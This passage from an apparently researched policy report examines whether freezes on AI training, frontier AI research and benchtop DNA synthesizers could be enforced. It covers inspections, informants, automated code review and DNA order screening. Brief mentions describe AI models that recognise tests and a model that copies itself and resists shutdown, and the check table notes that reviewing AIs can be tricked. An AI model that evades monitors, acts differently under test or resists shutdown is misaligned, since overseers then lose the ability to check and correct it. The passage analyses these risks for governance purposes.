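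Under MIRI's agreement, these groups would count as one, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together. Barnett considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory in unmonitored groups of chips, since a large model needs a lot of it. They could also reduce the number of chips allowed in each unmonitored group, which would bring many more owners under inspection. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a skilled operator might disguise them. Otherwise, intelligence agencies would have to find the network.

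Companies and smaller groups are still publishing better methods for distributed training. A government can restrict further research, but people will still know the methods already published.

### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) identifies fifteen ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings are Barnett's own judgment.

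| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments cannot track new chips | |
| **Training limits** | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Better training methods; new approaches to AI and greater use of inference |
| **Dangerous models** | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate by itself |
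| **Politics** | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states will not enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | |

Most of the reversible problems are political, and a government that was frightened enough could change its mind about inspections or enforcement. The nearly irreversible problems involve knowledge or software that people can copy. A hardware freeze could stop the number of chips from growing and make them easier to track, but it could not withdraw a published training method.

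The routes also reinforce one another. Eight of them could lead directly to someone training what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor or that someone could modify into a dangerous one, so the point of no return could come well before any model could cause a catastrophe itself.

After that point, governments would also have to control who ran the model. Deleting it would not guarantee that every copy was gone, because developers train a leading model across many chips and save copies as they go, which gives people many opportunities to keep one. Someone might also extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

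If only a few people had received the weights, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading. They would have little chance after a public release, because thousands of people could download the model and many could run it on a small group of chips. A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that considers shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

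Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return before passing it. He therefore recommends acting early, for example by counting existing chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning the hardware. These steps would cost far less than a freeze and would make a later one easier to enforce, but they would do little to slow the improvement in training methods. If those methods kept improving threefold a year, then after five more years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow developers to train a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, nearly half the computing xAI used to train Grok 4.

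## Could a ban on AI research be enforced?

Better training methods gradually undermine a limit on computing power, so MIRI's draft agreement also bans much of the research that produces them. Governments could probably enforce such a ban at well-known AI companies. A small secret project would be much harder to find, because testing a new idea often takes only a handful of chips. Even if some researchers evaded the ban, it could still slow research a great deal. But AI systems are starting to do research themselves, which weakens the checks best suited to catching secret work.

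### What the draft would forbid

The ban covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. Scher and colleagues include chip design partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They think much better training methods are possible, because people learn from far less data than today's models need. States could extend the ban to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if these looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

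Member states would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A division of the agreement's technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and could revise those decisions later. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel so the authorities could contain it.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal, but the boundary would be hard to draw. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a method for machine translation, an application that the draft might well have allowed. Alignment research is another difficult case, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is often also more capable. The halt is meant to give alignment researchers time, so a ban that stopped their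 work would defeat its purpose.

### How many people could do the work

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named for six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Only a few hundred of these may be critical. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. More broadly, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

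In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, MIRI's Aaron Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter to that research. Governments could plausibly track that many. But the estimate describes today's workforce, and over several decades newcomers could learn from existing papers and textbooks.

A ban could slow progress substantially even if some research continued. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement in training methods would shrink to about 12 per cent a year. Reaching Grok 4's abilities under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 57 years instead of 5.7. If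 training methods would otherwise have improved tenfold a year, it would take 27 years instead of 2.7.

A ban would probably reduce progress by less than it reduced effort, since the people still working might include a government's best researchers, and they might be well funded. Even so, the calculation is a good argument for a research ban, because even a ban that missed many violations could greatly extend the useful life of a computing limit.

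### Checks at known companies

Scher examines 28 measures in what MIRI describes as early work. Inspectors could be based permanently at companies that openly work on AI, as American nuclear inspectors have been at power plants since 1978. They could oversee monitoring software on researchers' computers, require approval of research plans, or make researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices. The table lists some of the other checks and the weaknesses Scher sees in them.

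| Check | What inspectors would look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of all company code | New training algorithms | The company might skip a review, or trick the reviewing AI |
| Review of training code at monitored data centres | Methods that nobody had published before the ban | Misses training at secret sites |
| Review of training data | Forbidden improvements, such as too much AI-generated text | Methods for proving which data a company used are not ready, and "improvement" is hard to define |
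| Monitoring of chip activity | Signs of a forbidden experiment | Permitted and forbidden experiments can look alike |
| Monitoring of what AI models write | Models planning or coding experiments | Users can disguise the work, and nearly all chips need monitoring |
| Tests of finished models | Unexplained gains in ability | Models may recognise a test, and a gain is only a reason to investigate |
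| Signed statements from several employees | False declarations | Ineffective against a highly competent violator |

Scher thinks automated reviews are the best way to monitor known companies, because software could report only suspected violations and keep the rest private. He also sees value in reviewing training code at monitored data centres. A secret group might discover a new method using a few chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so the group would want to test it in a large data centre. If inspectors monitored all large data centres, they could recognise the method when it was used there.

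### Finding secret research

Small experiments can still advance AI. In 2025, Barnett studied the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half had taken fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. MIRI's agreement would let anybody own twice that many chips without monitoring and use ten times as much computing without telling the authorities. Scher thinks a group of chips that small is effectively undetectable, so governments would have to look for the people using them instead.

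Informants are one of his preferred methods. He points to an American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crimes. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would offer informants and their families asylum, and would cancel any contract that required them to keep silent. It leaves out payments, which some states might see as bribing their citizens to betray them.

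American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent misconduct, though that could make it more dangerous for the researcher to answer honestly. Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and NSA require their staff to take the tests, but scientists have not established that they work for screening. Undercover agents could also pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepted.

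Searches might work better, because researchers keep notes and records of their experiments. But under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. The host country would also have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Inspectors could watch the site and search anyone leaving while they waited, but people inside would have plenty of time to erase files.

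Scher expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and calls secret data centres the hardest challenge. A project could use a secret data centre to test ideas and run AI models that do research. He is unsure how well the whole system would work and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), proposes a simpler approach called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, enter offices and data centres, and question employees, but they would have no power to run anything. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes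 and constantly save experiment logs, so they would mainly have to give inspectors read-only accounts.

Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and have AI agents search the rest of the records. They could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised, or a ban on further training that makes a model much more capable. AI Frontiers argues that none of this needs new technology, and that American and Russian inspectors did something similar when they counted each other's warheads.

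The claim is convincing for known companies because the method is ordinary auditing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic already plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. However, those evaluators will not be working for a rival government.

AI Frontiers replies that rival governments can get the companies' secrets anyway. Employees change jobs and publish their work, and spies can bribe insiders or break into computers. ChinaTalk adds that ideas spread at house parties in San Francisco. But Chinese companies are still months behind, so the leaks evidently do not give them everything. Direct access to an American company's code would give them more, and it would spread the training methods that a research ban is supposed to contain. That would shorten breakout time if the agreement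 collapsed.

Governments have rejected inspections before because they could expose other secrets. In talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. *Proving the Negative* warns that AI makes this problem worse, because software that searches records for violations can also work out things the inspectors were never meant to learn.

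A ban would be even harder to enforce on secret military research. MIRI's draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres, which would make the agreement easier to accept but leave an obvious place to hide a project. Whole-Lab Inspection covers only AI companies and relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find hidden projects. These methods could easily miss the few chips that small experiments need.

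### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. Both companies measured this themselves. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

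OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still needed human intervention. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

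Even if the companies have overstated their progress, counting human experts is a less reliable way to tell who could break a research ban than it was a year earlier. Scher argues that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI models become good enough at research, and after that needs only the chips. The project would then have few employees who could be interviewed by inspectors or become informants, which would undermine the methods he considers most effective against secret projects.

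It also makes existing models more dangerous. MIRI's draft would let people keep running these models, which Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic's figures cast doubt on that judgment. Governments could allow only approved models on monitored chips, limit the amount of code in training data, or require companies to guard their model weights more closely. Scher sees weaknesses in all of these measures. Nobody can reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and company security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

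Automation helps inspectors in one respect, because constantly monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people. Anthropic says it runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time on its main internal platform and checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Inspectors could use a similar system to look for forbidden research, but only on chips they knew about.

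In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a narrower policy to a ban. Governments would decide in advance at what point automated research becomes too dangerous. If companies reached that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can move resources quickly, but not necessarily to safety. In August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing.

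### Can governments hold back ideas?

American nuclear secrecy is a useful test. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment of its creation, even if its creator is a private citizen who has never seen a government file. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government went to court to stop publication, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The United States would face the same question if it tried to censor AI research.

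The government failed to keep the idea secret, but readers of the article could not build a hydrogen bomb because they could not get the materials. A published training method is much more useful to anyone who already has chips. Secrecy about AI research would therefore depend on controlling hardware, just as a hardware freeze depends on slowing research.

Cryptography may be a closer comparison to AI research, since private companies and academics did much of the work and could spread it as software. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996 and has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patent applications over the decades, but ordinary phones now use strong encryption.

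One advantage of a research ban over secrecy is that a discovery can't leak if nobody has made it. Scher expects secrecy to delay the spread of existing methods only temporarily. Open-source developers may be only several months behind the leading companies, and a valuable training secret is often small enough for an employee to remember.

### The cost to free inquiry

A research ban would put tens of thousands of scientists under official supervision and make some teaching and publishing illegal. Governments could use the interviews and workplace monitoring to harass critics, and cautious researchers would probably avoid legal work similar to what was banned. Scher himself warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research.

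Scher and colleagues reply that allowing the research would lead to more intrusive controls, because governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. They would rather restrict one field of research, and they expect this to do negligible harm outside AI. They also argue that without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom than the ban.

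This is a serious reply, but it assumes the ban would work. If law-abiding researchers stopped while a government continued in secret, the public would still suffer most of the harm to free inquiry but get much less protection.

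## Which biological equipment could be frozen?

The most practical target for a biological freeze is a new generation of benchtop synthesizers that make gene-length DNA, because few laboratories own one yet. The rest of the supply chain would be much harder to freeze, since about 200 companies make long DNA to order, simpler synthesizers have been on sale since the 1980s, and most other laboratory equipment has everyday uses in medicine and research. A single missing synthesizer might also be enough for a dangerous project, while an AI freeze could still work with some chips missing. Almost nobody in biosecurity is asking for a freeze, and most proposals are for screening, export controls or licences.

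### DNA made to order

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Short single strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, are routinely used in experiments and diagnostic tests. Gene-length DNA is harder to make because the company has to join many short strands and keep out errors. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) lists medicines, farm products and advanced fuels among the products that depend on synthetic DNA.

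IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) finds that complex gene synthesis is concentrated in a small number of companies and countries. It counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. The work is hard to replicate at home because uses such as gene therapy require very low error rates. It has nevertheless become cheap, with a typical gene-length order costing between $70 and $210. Synthesising a complete viral genome cost researchers $300,000 in 2002, and the same material would now cost less than $1,000.

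DNA synthesis is less concentrated than the chip industry, where only one company sells EUV machines. An agreement between the United States, China and the EU would cover about 70 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA, leaving roughly 60 elsewhere. These figures count companies, so they do not show how much of the world's DNA the largest ones make. Up to five times as many companies make oligos, which are short strands of DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) reports that new ways of assembling long DNA from short strands have made controls on gene-length orders insufficient by themselves. A freeze on gene-length production would have the same weakness.

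Monrad works at Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, and the IFP guide also came from its staff. With outside researchers, they assessed more than 200 other possible targets for government intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. A DNA order includes the sequence, which can show that a buyer wants part of a dangerous pathogen, while a pipette order gives almost no evidence of the buyer's intentions.

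This argument strongly supports checking orders, but it is a weak reason to freeze the companies that receive them. If DNA companies could not expand, some of their customers would buy benchtop machines instead, and nobody outside their own laboratories would see what they made.

### What benchtop machines can make

A modern benchtop synthesizer is about the size of a small refrigerator. The older chemical method adds one letter of DNA at a time, and each addition fails on a small share of strands. If each addition succeeds with probability *p*, a share *p*ⁿ of strands is perfect after *n* additions. At an illustrative success rate of 99.5 per cent, about 55 per cent of strands would be perfect after 120 additions, but only about one in 1,800 after 1,500. Benchtop machines therefore make short strands, which users must join to get longer DNA.

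Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, found nine companies with products on sale or in late development in April 2026. Machines that use chemical synthesis made strands of up to about 200 letters. The enzyme-based machine from the French company DNA Script made strands of 120 letters, or 165 with a special version of the process. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) gives the DNA Script machine's price as $292,000.

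The American company Telesis Bio sells the BioXp, one model of which can produce DNA up to 7,000 letters long. In 2024 IFP described the BioXp as assembling small pieces of DNA rather than synthesising them, and priced another model at $418,700. Evonetix, in Britain, and Switchback Systems also promise gene-length DNA, but neither had a machine in ordinary commercial use by April 2026.

Rossa compiled the inventory for a hackathon, partly with AI tools, and did not systematically cover Asian manufacturers. At least one Chinese company, Tsingke, makes a synthesizer for short strands. Governments would need a much better census, particularly in China, before they could freeze anything.

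For now, benchtop machines are most useful for laboratories that need short strands of DNA quickly. DNA Script says its machine can deliver them in a few hours, which appeals to researchers far from the big suppliers. The company has signed up distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan (The Scientist, *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis*) and another for India (SelectScience, *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*). A synthesizer makes only DNA. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that turning DNA into a weapon would take many more steps and extensive biological expertise.

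#### What enzymes might change

Enzymatic synthesis produces less toxic waste than the chemical method and makes the machines easier to operate. It may also be faster and more accurate. In 2024 IFP gave error rates of about one in 70,000 letters for a commercial enzymatic process and one in 7,500 for industrial chemical synthesis. Both figures come from large suppliers that can check and correct their DNA before shipping it, so a benchtop machine might make considerably more errors.

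Enzymes alone have not yet produced long strands on a benchtop. DNA Script's limit is 165 letters. A bigger change would come from a machine that made short strands and assembled them into genes without a skilled operator. In 2024 IFP asked professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus when such machines might arrive and how many would sell. The forecasts seem to exclude machines like the BioXp that only assemble DNA.

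| Question | Central forecast | Middle half of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| When will a machine that makes 5,000 letters be on sale? | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| When will a machine that makes 10,000 letters be on sale? | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| What will the cheapest 5,000-letter machine cost in 2030? | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| How many 1,000-letter machines will have been sold by 2030? | 92 | 17 to 297 |
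| How many 5,000-letter machines will have been sold by 2030? | 54 | 11 to 172 |

Demand for advanced DNA synthesizers could be weak. DNA companies already sell DNA close to cost, sometimes below it, and they can adopt the same enzymes in their own factories. A laboratory that buys a synthesizer has to pay for the machine up front and then keep buying supplies. If the market stays this small, a ban on advanced machines would burden few laboratories and do little to limit the machines' spread.

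If the market for benchtop synthesizers grows, acting early would be far easier than acting late. The IFP guide calls the number in use today small, and argues that building controls into new machines is much easier than adding them to thousands of old ones. Governments enforcing a freeze could also trace a hundred owners much more easily than ten thousand. But as of November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on the security of these machines.

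Used machines would also be difficult to control. Chemical synthesizers have been sold for more than forty years, so many older ones may have been resold, and a ban on new ones would make them more valuable. In 2021 the maker of the BioXp, a newer machine, discovered that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries, possibly in violation of American law.

### Supplies and laboratories

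A synthesizer needs a steady supply of chemicals or enzymes. If governments stopped the supply, synthesizers already in laboratories would become useless once stocks ran out. This gives a biological freeze one advantage over a freeze on AI chips, which keep working for years with only electricity and cooling.

Supplies would be easiest to control for the machines that make the longest DNA because, according to Rossa, each works only with its manufacturer's own supplies. The chemical machines from Biolytic and LGC accept supplies from several companies, so cutting off those supplies would disrupt a wider market. Some newer products are kits that run on general-purpose laboratory robots rather than dedicated synthesizers, so a freeze limited to synthesizers would miss them.

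Automated laboratories could become more important than any single machine. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that a customer designs remotely. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project at Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston. Over six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments to make a common test protein more cheaply. The cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in earlier work by another team. Ginkgo's staff and OpenAI chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the robots ran them. People also improved some of the ingredients.

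A novice who could send instructions to an automated laboratory would need much less practical skill. However, the laboratory's operator would know who the customer was and could refuse the work, so checking customers before each job seems a better fit here than a freeze. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on the security of automated laboratories and contract research companies.

High-containment laboratories have sealed rooms and filtered air to keep dangerous organisms away from staff and the public. These specialised buildings are much easier to find than a benchtop machine. Freezing their number could reduce the risk of accidents by limiting how many places handle the most dangerous organisms. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* lists a catastrophic accident at an accredited university laboratory among its main concerns. A freeze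 would do much less against people who ignore safety rules. American authorities have found unlicensed biological laboratories only by chance. Stopping the building of safe laboratories could also push some risky work into less suitable ones.

### Is equipment the remaining barrier?

The argument for freezing biological equipment is much stronger if AI removes the need for expertise. The largest public experiment on this question suggests that AI models had not done so by mid-2025.

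For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

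Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. But 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

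The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but about 94 per cent still failed to complete the core tasks. Lack of skill was therefore a major barrier even for people who had the equipment. The trial did not test how hard it would be for a novice to obtain that equipment, so it cannot show how much protection a freeze would add. The tasks were also simpler than a complete project, though participants might have done better with more than eight weeks.

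In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only reason people failed. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show a larger benefit, but participants would still have to turn accurate advice into success at the bench. The IFP guide predicts that the 2025 result is "more likely than not to be the last null finding of its kind". The guide's writers work for an organization that helped fund the trial.

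AI developers have also become more cautious. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened the safeguards on their models, although it calls the evidence on the size of the threat mixed. A company may add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, so their addition is weaker evidence of a threat than a laboratory trial. These safeguards also do nothing about models from less careful developers. In 2025, only 3 per cent of specialised biological design tools had any safety measures.

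If AI models do replace much of the expertise, automated laboratories could weaken the remaining physical barrier, because customers can use the laboratories' equipment without owning it.

### Why small leaks matter more

The table compares AI chips with benchtop synthesizers. The chip figures draw on the estimates in earlier sections.

| | AI chips | Benchtop synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed for serious harm | More than 100,000 to train a new leading model today; far fewer to modify or run an existing one | Possibly one, together with other equipment and considerable skill |
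| Visibility | Satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips, but not 100 | Fits on a table in an ordinary laboratory |
| Cost | About $30,000 each, or $3 billion for 100,000 | About $290,000 to $420,000 for advanced machines |
| Ease of copying | Very hard; depends on machines that only ASML sells | Easier for short strands, which use decades-old chemistry; harder for gene-length DNA |
| Civilian uses | Chatbots, weather forecasting, medical imaging, research | Diagnostic tests, medicines, crops, fuels |

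A freeze on training leading AI models can tolerate many small violations, as long as the violators cannot combine their chips. If a hundred people each hid a hundred chips, together they would have only a tenth of the minimum Fithian gives for training GPT-6 Astra. Hidden synthesizers are harder to tolerate, because each capable one would be a risk on its own.

The forecasters' central figure for 2030 is 92 advanced synthesizers worldwide. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen or secretly sold in any year, the chance of losing at least one over thirty years would be 1 − 0.999²⁷⁶⁰, or about 94 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, governments would have to reduce the yearly risk for each machine to about one in 26,000, and few industries protect ordinary equipment that well.

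Losing a machine would rarely lead to a catastrophe, because few thieves would have both the wish and the ability to make a biological weapon. A freeze that lost some machines could therefore still reduce the risk. But it could not give governments much confidence that nobody had the means to make such a weapon. Advocates of an AI freeze hope to achieve that kind of confidence with chips.

IFP argues that biological controls can be useful even if they have a gap. In American cities where some drivers hid radio trackers in their cars, car thefts fell sharply even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. Similarly, someone who cannot tell which DNA companies check orders may decide not to risk ordering. Every order is another chance to get caught, but someone who already has an unmonitored synthesizer no longer runs that risk, so deterrence is weaker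 for machines than for services.

The advantage of AI chips may not last either. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If somebody published a dangerous model that ran on a few chips, a small leak would matter as much for AI as it does for biology.

The two freezes would also have different targets. An AI freeze is mainly meant to stop large companies and powerful states. A rich state already has DNA suppliers, trained staff and laboratory robots, so denying it benchtop synthesizers would hardly slow a biological weapons programme. *Two case studies in using export controls to prevent bioterrorism*, a 2023 student project by Christopher and Rachel, concludes that controls on these machines should focus on terrorists and poorer states. Terrorist groups are harder to identify in advance, and they would not take part in negotiations between governments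 over a freeze.

### Who wants which kind of freeze?

A ban on all new synthesizers would stop sales of even the simple machines that make short strands. No prominent biosecurity organisation appears to advocate this. The closest idea is Bostrom's suggestion of leaving synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. White (2021), in *Safeguarding Benchtop DNA Synthesis* (Federation of American Scientists), argues instead for letting researchers use the machines if manufacturers build in safeguards. The IFP guide is even further from a freeze, as it calls for "vastly more" of the gene therapies, diagnostics and vaccines that cheap DNA makes possible.

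A ban on more capable machines would let companies keep selling today's short-strand synthesizers but forbid anything above a set limit. That limit could come from existing export rules. The United States and the other members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological equipment, restrict exports of automated machines that can make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 letters. These rules do not cover domestic sales. A worldwide ban would be a much bigger step, and nobody prominent seems to be proposing one.

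Since the BioXp already exceeds 1,500 letters, governments would also have to decide whether to withdraw or exempt it. A length limit would weaken over time because machines below it become more useful as people get better at joining short strands, just as better training methods weaken a limit on computing. Officials can extend the list of controlled equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) did so by adding automated machines that make peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Christopher and Rachel worry about bioterrorism but would still relax export controls for most countries once the machines had built-in checks on sequences and sellers had to vet their customers.

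Licensing has more support. The Belfer Center has proposed approving buyers and registering equipment. In 2024 IFP proposed requiring a security certificate for every benchtop synthesizer before sale, and having sellers check the buyers of both machines and supplies. DNA companies mostly ask for rules on orders. Gammack, who heads one such company, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that Congress should make screening mandatory, since companies that skip it can win business from those that do not.

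One licensing proposal could later be used to impose a freeze. Srimokla and Petrie (2026), in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, borrow ideas from the control of AI chips to design a synthesizer that will not run without a regulator's digital signature. Laboratories could use the machines normally as long as the regulator kept approving their work. In an emergency, the regulator could halt every machine with this feature by no longer approving new work. Synthesizers sold before governments required the feature would keep running, so the option is most useful if the requirement starts while few advanced machines are in use.

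## Could limits on biological equipment be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce limits on DNA-making equipment against companies, universities and most individuals, but not against a determined state. Today's rules mainly cover orders for DNA, though a new American policy also covers some benchtop machines. The main precedent for restricting states is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly violated for nearly two decades.

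### From order to shipment

Gammack describes how DNA companies like his screen orders. A customer sends the sequence they want as a computer file, and the company's software compares it with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, production can begin. If something does, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

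Checking the customer takes more work than checking the sequence. Free software can compare thousands of letters a second, but somebody has to look up the customer's publications and employer and search sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which each customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which did not reduce accuracy. For a customer who placed only one order of $70, at the low end for gene-length DNA, the human check would add 20 per cent to the cost and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

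Near matches are also expensive to review. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so screening software flags legitimate orders. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that each near match takes up a highly paid employee's time, and that screening costs stay roughly fixed while the price of DNA keeps falling.

Finally, responsible companies keep a record of what they made and for whom. If several orders each looked harmless alone, investigators could later connect them and trace the buyer. Many large companies follow a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009. Membership is voluntary, and Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

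### What tests of screening have found

In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Nearly twenty years later, Sentinel Bio staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office and were asked no questions, as they describe in the IFP guide. A fragment is far from a complete virus, but both purchases show that a company can ship such DNA without checking the buyer.

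Larger tests have had similar results. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though other experts disputed its methods. IFP says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion, with some companies not screening at all and others claiming to screen but doing it badly. The researchers sensibly kept these results private to avoid revealing weaknesses, but this means outsiders cannot check how often screening fails.

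The screening software has also needed repairs. In computer-based tests published in *Science* in October 2025, screening programs missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show the designs would be dangerous, and that suppliers issued fixes before the paper appeared. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that advances in AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further changes.

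Typical screening also raises many false alarms, according to Transformer. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nearly every alarm is presumably false. Screening shorter pieces could produce more of them, because a short sequence carries less information about its origin. However, IFP says the free program SecureDNA can screen pieces of only 30 letters with few false alarms.

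### The law in late 2026

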